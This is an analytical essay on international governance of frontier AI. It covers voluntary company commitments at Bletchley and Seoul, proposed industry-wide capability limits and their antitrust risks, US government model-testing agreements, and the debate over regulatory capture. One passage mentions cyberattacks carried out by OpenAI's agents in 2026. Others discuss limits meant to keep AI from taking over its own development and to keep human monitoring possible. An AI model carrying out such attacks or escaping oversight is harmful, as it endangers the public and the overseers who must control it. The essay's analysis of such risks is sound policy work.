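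Ball argues that private governance can cross borders more easily than governments can, and he proposes a scheme to gain that benefit without a treaty. A legislature would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, and a government would oversee those bodies. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for harm) when customers misused their models. Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, with safeguards against competing through leniency.

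Ball would have private certifiers oversee the company rather than individual models, because models change almost weekly and any fixed technical threshold soon covers systems that are no longer at the frontier. This suits a company with operations in several countries. A certifier can also take on a foreign client without negotiating with the client's government. However, the reward for certification is protection from American lawsuits under American law, and a French court would have no reason to recognise that protection unless France passed a similar law. Inspections could therefore become international fairly easily, but the incentive to accept them would still depend on each country's legislature. Companies would be the certifiers' clients in this system and would not have to be parties to an agreement between states.

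### The pace of treaties and models

AI capabilities are advancing faster than governments can regulate them. Bremmer and Suleyman pointed out that European digital regulation had taken a decade or more, and that the AI Act, still a draft in 2023, would not fully apply until at least 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would have grown about 32-fold in the twenty months between the European Union signing the Council of Europe convention and ratifying it.

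Companies can make promises quickly. Amodei published his essay in mid-September, and on 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. But the accord may have come quickly partly because it demanded little. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

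States can also move fast when an agreement requires little of them. China ratified the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization within four months of the signing ceremony. Adding companies could slow negotiations over a more demanding agreement. Ho and colleagues warn that setting standards tends to be slow, especially when the process is international and involves many kinds of participants. They suggest working with faster expert bodies or starting with a small group of states at the frontier. The pace of AI is a good reason to obtain interim promises that companies can update quickly, but a weaker reason to give companies a permanent place in the negotiations.

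### A few developers at the frontier

A pledge is practical because there are so few frontier developers that a government can meet all their chief executives at once. Their practices may also spread to smaller companies, which Ball expects to treat them as a benchmark. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how practices might spread through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible where a few firms compete for the same researchers.

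The small number of frontier AI companies also makes regulation practical, as Belfield argued. Ball notes that governments can follow frontier development without a large increase in capacity because so few firms do it. Having so few companies therefore strengthens the case for company promises and the case for ordinary law about equally.

A promise about the frontier also covers a given capability only for a while. Ball estimates that a capability which is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year, putting it within reach of many more developers. Bremmer and Suleyman say that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology, since a single dangerous model could do great harm. On that view, a pledge by the leading companies could gain time, but it would need a way to reach those that had not signed. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted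 joining to be easy and leaving to be hard, but companies can easily withdraw from a voluntary promise.

### Limits agreed between developers

The idea of an agreed limit on AI progress returned in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. It also found that AI leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had modelled the same problem in 2019.

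Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Companies would be parties to the agreement in the second step, but Amodei leaves the global negotiation to states. He says the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

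Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that in late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits with a shared measure. Altman and Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, asking developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

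OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*].

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Better models score lower, so a limit on capability would in practice be a minimum perplexity. The measure is appealing because it is a single number, but developers would have to test on the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it into tokens.

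A limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model capable, such as its ability to use tools or carry out a plan. A developer could also stay within the limit by making its model worse at predicting the test text without making it less useful. The most serious weakness is probably that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer that had reached the limit could use it to keep making its models more powerful without breaking the agreement.

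Amodei published the second part of his essay, addressed largely to legislators, on the same day as OpenAI's statement. He proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and pacing of the frontier. As first steps, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

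Neither statement is yet an agreement. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Anthropic had set a higher standard earlier in the year, when it wrote in an essay quoted by Felstead that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it "and who adjudicates". Embedded evaluators could do some of the checking, but someone would still have to act on their findings. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that starting with domestic regulation may be better than waiting for international coordination. Under domestic regulation, governments would provide the adjudicator.

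### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement between developers to limit their models could also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anti-competitive agreements, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever their justification. Felstead, a competition law researcher, gives agreements to restrict output as a standard example. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors not to develop or release products.

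The legal risk depends on the scheme's design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are notified and pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's products. A formal agreement between the companies carries the greatest risk. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

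Safety may not be a sufficient defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to developers facing a catastrophic risk to people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state prosecutors who need not follow federal policy.

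Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported in September that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on public statements by Amodei, who had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman, who had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. These remarks do not prove an agreement, but the lawsuit shows how easily a public call for coordination can be used as evidence in court.

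The companies have sought an antitrust exemption, with little success so far. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" implies that they wanted to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has questioned the sincerity of companies that seek safety regulation and antitrust exemptions together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

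Companies can still do a good deal of joint safety work without an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law permits more of this work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told American regulators that the central question is whether cooperation is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. By that test, shared safety research or incident reports should be much easier to defend than a shared limit on capability. Ball proposes that a government or private intermediary pass safety information between companies, because direct exchanges could break the law.

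A government's presence at the signing would not by itself protect companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it lawful. The same reasoning could count against developers who agreed on limits at a summit and relied on the host governments' approval. An American exemption would not cover them abroad. The European Union, for example, has its own ban on anti-competitive agreements and decides its own exceptions.

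Competition law is a much smaller obstacle when companies give advice, or when each makes its own promise to a government about testing or disclosure. It is most serious when companies bind one another to a limit, which is the form of participation developers now say they need. Felstead thinks a statute is the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at specified thresholds, obeying would not be a conspiracy, and their home government would be regulating them, as advocates of state-only agreements wanted. The companies could lawfully campaign for the statute together, because American law generally protects joint petitions to government, even for rules that would reduce competition.

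## What developers agreed to at Bletchley Park and Seoul

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, companies joined governments in acknowledging that frontier models need testing. In Seoul six months later, each company made promises about its own conduct. Companies agreed to much less at these first two AI summits than developers proposed in late 2026, when they suggested limits that would have competitors make promises to one another. Ministers and journalists often described the Bletchley and Seoul texts as stronger than they are, but judging whether a company has kept a promise requires knowing the exact wording.

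### The Bletchley testing statement

The Bletchley Park summit produced two texts. On 1 November, governments alone agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The British chair issued a statement on safety testing the next day, and only that statement names companies.

The UK government listed the government participants as leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The ten industry participants were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Google owns Google DeepMind, so the list covers nine corporate groups.

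All the participants acknowledged that developers should build frontier AI safely, and that someone must rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after deployment. They also agreed that safety is a shared responsibility, in which developers "devise and conduct safety testing" and find technical ways to reduce risks and fix vulnerabilities. Developers run these tests themselves, and most were already doing so.

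Governments took on more, though almost all of it in the form of plans. They planned to:

- invest in public capacity for testing and safety research, "depending on their circumstances";
- work with companies and with other governments on this research;
- share test results, where it was safe to do so, with other countries where a model would be deployed;
- develop best practices and explore exchanges of skills and staff;
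- arrange joint research on the science of testing;
- work towards shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

Some of these items are hedged twice, such as the statement that governments "will plan to collaborate" with one another. Only the British institute already existed.

No company commits in the statement to giving a government a model. In the closest passage, governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their countries, in line with local law. A government could do that by legislating, by asking companies to cooperate or by encouraging them to hire outside testers. The promise to share results does not require companies to provide models either, because governments make it to one another and it assumes that a government already has results to share. Refusing all outside testing would be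 hard to reconcile with the shared aim of collaboration, but a company could turn down any particular request for early access without contradicting the text.

### How ministers and the press described it

Public descriptions of the agreement were stronger from the start. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a "historic agreement" in a UK government press release issued the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. He said that only the companies had tested their own models until then, and that they should not "mark their own homework". Some of his guests were more careful. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments would not mean much without more accountability. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic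 welcomed the new British institute, and Amodei looked forward to working closely with it, but neither promised in his quoted remarks to hand over a model.

In *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, a written statement to the UK Parliament on 9 November 2023, the technology minister Paul Scully went further than the chair's statement. He reported a "joint agreement" that frontier models would undergo safety tests before and after launch, and wrote that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next version of their models. He also welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the institute so that it could test models before deployment, though the chair's statement contains no such commitment from any company.

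Companies may have given ministers these assurances in conversation or by letter, in which case Scully could have been right about the summit even though the statement does not support his claim. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* supports this possibility, reporting that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before deployment. The statement names ten participants without singling out four, so the magazine was presumably describing some other understanding. The public cannot tell which companies gave an unpublished assurance, which models it covered or how early testers were to have them, so it is hard to hold the companies to account or to settle later arguments about whether they broke their word.

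The law firm Pinsent Masons also described an "agreement on testing" that provided for governments to build their own capacity and promoted shared standards. That is a fair summary of the governments' plans, but "agreement" suggests obligations on both sides, and the companies had hardly any.

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government published an overview of emerging safety practices, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI responded by publishing their own safety policies. In Seoul, companies promised to publish such documents by a deadline.

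### The Seoul commitments

The UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Every company from the Bletchley list agreed to them, and seven organisations joined: Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The total was therefore sixteen. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai signed up on 7 February 2025, which brought it to twenty. These four had very little time, since signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the AI Action Summit in Paris, which opened the following Monday. (That summit is a different event from the Paris signing of November 2026.)

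Governments did not sign the companies' text in Seoul, and their leaders issued a separate declaration. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, lists the same ten countries and the European Union as the Bletchley testing statement. In the declaration, the leaders note the companies' commitments but do not take responsibility for them. Companies and governments had appeared together in the Bletchley text, which committed the companies to little, but they issued separate texts in Seoul, when the companies made substantive commitments.

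The commitments aim for companies to manage risks effectively (paragraphs I to V), be accountable for doing so (paragraph VI) and be suitably open with outsiders (paragraphs VII and VIII).

| Paragraph | What the company promises | What it can still decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks across its life, including before deployment | Whether to assess them before and during training, which it does "as appropriate" |
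| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to monitor how close a model is to them | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model weights | Which protective measures to use |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
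| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all of this | How much to spend |
| VI | To keep to paragraphs I to V and assign roles and resources for the purpose | What counts as sufficient resources |
| VII | To be open with the public about how it is carrying out the commitments | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders help to assess its risks and its safety framework | Whether to involve any, since the text adds "if at all" |

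Paragraph VI, the only paragraph in the section on accountability, requires a signatory to review its own governance and assign clear responsibilities, but not to answer to anyone outside the company. Paragraph VIII is more useful than it looks, because a company that lets no outsider check its work can comply only by saying so publicly.

The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, including having people attack their models to find weaknesses, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, guarding against theft by insiders and helping users to recognise AI-generated content. Most of the list is loosely worded. For example, a single meeting might satisfy the commitment to "work toward" sharing information.

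Publishing a safety framework was the easiest promise to check, because it had a deadline and anyone could look for the document. The UK government announced the commitments in a press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, in which Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said he expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. A published framework helps with that if its thresholds are precise enough for a reader to notice when a model has crossed one. Under the Seoul text, companies should give examples of intolerable situations and explain how they chose their thresholds. It "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached them, but the text doesn't specify who should be able to do so.

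### The link to agreements between states

Under Paragraph II, companies' thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". The agreements that apply therefore depend on where a company has its headquarters, not where people use its models.

Suppose the United States and France agreed to a treaty against releasing any model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Under the Seoul text, OpenAI and Mistral should then bring their thresholds into line with the treaty, even if they had signed nothing new and neither country had yet passed a law. States could therefore raise the standard for companies after the companies had made their commitments. On this point the Seoul commitments fit the state-centric view fairly well, because they make a company's promise subordinate to its government's agreements.

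In 2024 there was little for the clause to apply to. The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons are plainly relevant to a model that could help someone make them, but neither sets a limit on how much help a model may give. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that, on the last day of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds and to aim for proposals before the Paris summit. It is uncertain whether the clause would have covered such thresholds, even if governments had agreed on them. A ministerial statement has no parties in the treaty sense, but the drafters did not define "agreements" or "party", so a broad reading could include political declarations.

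On a strict reading, the clause could also mean that two companies with equally dangerous models have to align with different treaties, or that one has no treaty to align with. Cohere is headquartered in Canada, which has no recorded ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention, so the clause does not make the convention a standard for Cohere. China has ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, so that agreement could count for Zhipu.ai, but the official accounts mention no risk thresholds in it. The drafters also used "should" in this clause, but "will" in the paragraph's main promise.

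### Working through the promise not to deploy

The strongest promise in the Seoul text is in paragraph IV, where companies commit not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. To see the practical effect, suppose a signatory has trained a model with enough biological knowledge to help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, and wants to release it next month.

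Under the Seoul commitments, each company was to set its own risk thresholds, without government approval, and publish them by the next summit, in France. Press coverage did not always make this clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported under a subheading that AI risk thresholds were "to be decided in France", which suggests that governments and companies would settle them together there.

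The company can also choose what kind of threshold to have. It might base one on capability, so that the model crosses the line once it can do a certain task. Or it might base one on estimated risk, which takes safeguards into account. Take the second kind. Let *r* be the company's estimate of the yearly chance that the model, without safeguards, would contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and let *s* be the share of that risk which the safeguards remove. With a threshold *T*, the company may deploy the model if

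*r*(1 − *s*) < *T*.

If *r* is 4 per cent and *T* is 1 per cent, to use invented figures, the safeguards must remove more than 75 per cent of the risk. If the company thinks they remove 80 per cent, it will put the remaining risk at 0.8 per cent and can go ahead. If they actually remove 70 per cent, the remaining risk is 1.2 per cent, a level at which the company has promised not to go ahead. The decision can depend on a modest difference in an estimate that is very hard to make, and the company that wants to launch the model makes that estimate.

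Paragraph IV explicitly leaves the judgment to the company, since signatories may continue "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. They should consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate, so a government institute that had tested the model could object. The company would have to take the objection into account, but it could still disagree and release the model.

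If the company finds that the model exceeds the risk threshold, it has no express duty to report this promptly to anyone. Paragraph VII requires openness about how the company is carrying out its commitments, except where information would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. A finding that a model can help people make viruses might well fall under the exception for risk. The company should then give the details to trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate. The text sets no deadline for this, does not mention telling other developers, whose models may be only weeks behind, and gives other governments no right to the information.

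The company then applies its own procedure. It can add safeguards and test again as often as it likes. The promise to stop takes effect only if nothing works, and even then its scope is uncertain. A model that fails a test just before release has already been through most of its development, so "not to develop" can only mean doing no further work on it. The text also does not define "deploy". If the word covers only release to customers, the company could go on using the model internally, perhaps to help build its successor. The shutdown promise in the Paris text of 2026 avoids this doubt by expressly including internal use.

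A company could also move the threshold. The introduction to the commitments allows signatories' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve with the science, provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. Read literally, this could let a company withdraw even paragraph IV's promise to stop, as long as it explains why. The more natural reading is that companies may change their methods but must still reach the same outcome. However, that outcome is only that they "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", which leaves room for argument.

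The text sets no penalty if the company releases the model anyway, and creates no body to hear complaints. The company's home government could criticise it or use existing legal powers. Some supporters of the commitments whom the British government quoted had this weakness in mind. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments could help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

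The promise still has some content. If a company publishes a threshold and then releases a model above it, journalists, employees and customers can point to the broken promise. This works best for capability thresholds, because outsiders can often test what a released model can do. It works much less well for the example above, where outsiders would have to dispute the company's private estimate of *s*.

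### Testing agreements with the American institute

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government access to unreleased models in separate deals with the American AI safety institute. The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a memorandum of understanding with each company on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each memorandum as a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

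This is more specific than anything in the Bletchley statement, since it names the company, the government body and the time of access. However, NIST's summary does not define a "major" new model, set a minimum testing period or specify any consequence if the institute finds something alarming. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, under a headline about the companies "handing over" their models. These descriptions can both be true, since the companies were agreeing to hand over models but a court could not have forced them to do so.

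The institute, by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that these build on earlier partnerships, which the government had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The published terms differ noticeably from those of 2024:

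- Evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings.
- Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what a model is capable of when nothing holds it back.
- The stated purposes include understanding national security risks and "the state of international AI competition", as well as prompting voluntary improvements to products.

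NIST reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

In the virus example, these agreements would let government scientists examine the model without its safeguards and form their own view of *r*. They could then test the safeguards and form a view of *s*. But the published terms don't let them stop the release. The company would still make that decision, though it would have better advice, and officials would know about any advice it ignored.

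A broader American arrangement followed within a month. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The severe risks in the Seoul commitments are much broader, and a model that was dangerous only in biology might not qualify under the order. A developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the model goes to other trusted partners, so a company that offered two days would be within the wording. The order also says that the section must not be read as authority for compulsory licensing.

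Companies reviewed the resulting framework at the White House on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that those present agreed to it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it, so its terms are known only from people familiar with the discussions. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to exclude models with downloadable weights. Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, which saves testers from evaluating a version that will soon change but leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

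One reported term goes beyond anything in the earlier testing announcements. Nolan, citing Axios, wrote that during the review the model would stay in a high-security environment and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. If that is accurate, the framework restricts internal use, which the Seoul text left unclear. But the main advantage of the Seoul commitments is that anyone can compare a company's conduct with its promise, and a secret text prevents this. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the most important technology in the world could not have "secret, voluntary rules".

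The American government has used compulsion as well as consent. Forlini reported that in June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again. The government could impose the controls under its existing legal powers whether or not Anthropic had agreed to testing.

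The September White House accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", leaves checking to private auditors. Its signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the commitment "morally binding". By November the American centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

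## The charge of regulatory capture

Critics see private meetings, such as the White House review of the American testing framework in August 2026, as the way an industry gains control of its own regulation. Economists and political scientists had argued about regulatory capture, and what would prove it, for half a century before the charge became common in debates about AI.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

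In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state has a power to coerce that no private body shares, and an industry can use it to win subsidies, restrict substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to also seek control over entry, since licensing rules keep out new competitors who would otherwise take a share of any cash subsidy. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

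Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. If regulation followed economic interests, the limits should have been stricter where railways mostly carried goods over short distances, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. The data fitted this prediction, and these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Texas and Louisiana favoured the railways more openly, by letting a truck that served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the trains, carry twice the load of a truck that served two.

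People now closely associate Stigler with the idea of regulatory capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A retrospective in ProMarket lists several weaknesses in the article, the first being that its famous line about industry acquiring regulation overclaims.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people very often misdiagnose capture. One of their examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, to a railway president. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator, because the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence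 that the railways had captured the Commission, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected. They also complain that people who allege capture tend to want the rule abolished when it might only need repair.

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a demanding definition, under which capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest requires, show that regulation has moved away from it, and show that the industry both wanted the change and brought it about. A weak rule is not enough, since officials can write weak rules without the industry's help. A successful lobbying campaign is not enough either if the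 result was good for the public.

The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using statutes as a proxy for it, so that capture means policy that serves the industry at the expense of what the legislature intended. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. The statutory test works reasonably well for an agency that applies a law, but badly for the Bletchley statement or the Seoul commitments, which had no statute behind them, so a critic has to propose and defend another standard.

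### What policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful study of how regulatory capture can happen in AI policy. Wei conducted 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were American, and four interviews were with experts from European or British organisations. Wei showed them a table of ways an industry might influence policy, let them add others, and asked which mattered most for AI.

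Interviewees described agenda-setting as important in 15 of the interviews, and advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings, in 13. They cited academic capture, in which company money and computing power affect what researchers study, in ten interviews, and information management, in which companies withhold inconvenient facts or release flattering ones, in nine. The social and intellectual status of technology executives came up in seven, as did influence over the media.

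Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, but they worried about how much influence companies had, and mostly feared that it would lead to weak regulation or none. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, particularly when it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack.

The numbers count interviews in which participants, after a prompt, treated a channel as important. They do not measure how often that channel changed a policy. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They studied American domestic policy before the Seoul summit, and they warn that capture in international institutions may look very different. The interviewees also disagreed about the public interest. They named 14 separate goals for AI regulation,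 and only preventing harm had wide support.

### Setting the agenda at Bletchley Park

Unions and campaigners had made the agenda-setting charge before the first summit opened. On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter, announced in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data, a British campaign group, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. The TUC listed the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

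The letter, as UNI Global Union quotes it, called the summit "a closed-door event" preoccupied with the remote existential risks of frontier AI, "systems built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". It said AI was already harming millions of people. The TUC's Kate Bell gave hiring and firing decisions as examples. CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), from civil society groups that did get into the summit, similarly asked governments to prioritize regulating well-established harms, such as those from automated decisions about social benefits.

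If companies had steered governments towards distant dangers and away from present ones, they would have benefited greatly without having to defeat any particular rule. But Sunak had his own reasons for discussing distant dangers. Computer Weekly reported him as saying that people need not lose sleep over existential risk at that point, but that the consequences would be so serious that governments should reach a shared understanding of it. Preventing a catastrophe is also in the public interest, whether or not companies favour the topic. After the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026, the letter's description of frontier risks as remote looks weaker than its complaint about the guest list.

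Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, took part in the second day of the summit. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, warned the ministers and executives there of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" over the economy and social institutions. She argued that if everyone at the summit assumed larger models were better and inevitable, demand would grow for the chips, cloud computing and data that very few companies controlled. She described herself as one of "woefully few" civil society voices in the room. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* reported that there were three.

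Kak did not ask for companies to leave. She said the discussion benefited from many perspectives but that people who represented the public should lead it, and she hoped later summits would be broader. She welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but called the voluntary consensus fragile until lawmakers wrote it into national law. The unions wanted seats for working people. Kak and the unions objected to who had been invited and who was in charge, which is different from arguing that states should negotiate alone.

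### Information and the outlook of officials

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials rely on industry because they are aware of how little they know, and that the dominant technology companies that supply the expertise "are not disinterested". A company can benefit from this reliance without lying. One of Wei's interviewees compared the situation to arguing with the military about strategy when the military produces all the statistics. Another complained that OpenAI had disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

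Keeping companies out of negotiations would not solve this, because they would still hold the information and officials would have even less of it. Independent testing by government institutes is a better solution, and Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, along with independent funding. But the source of the expertise matters. Companies have helped to fund technical posts in Congress, and a former staffer told Wei that more technical knowledge in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because industry had made the staff more sympathetic to it, or because the staff had learned why some proposals would not work.

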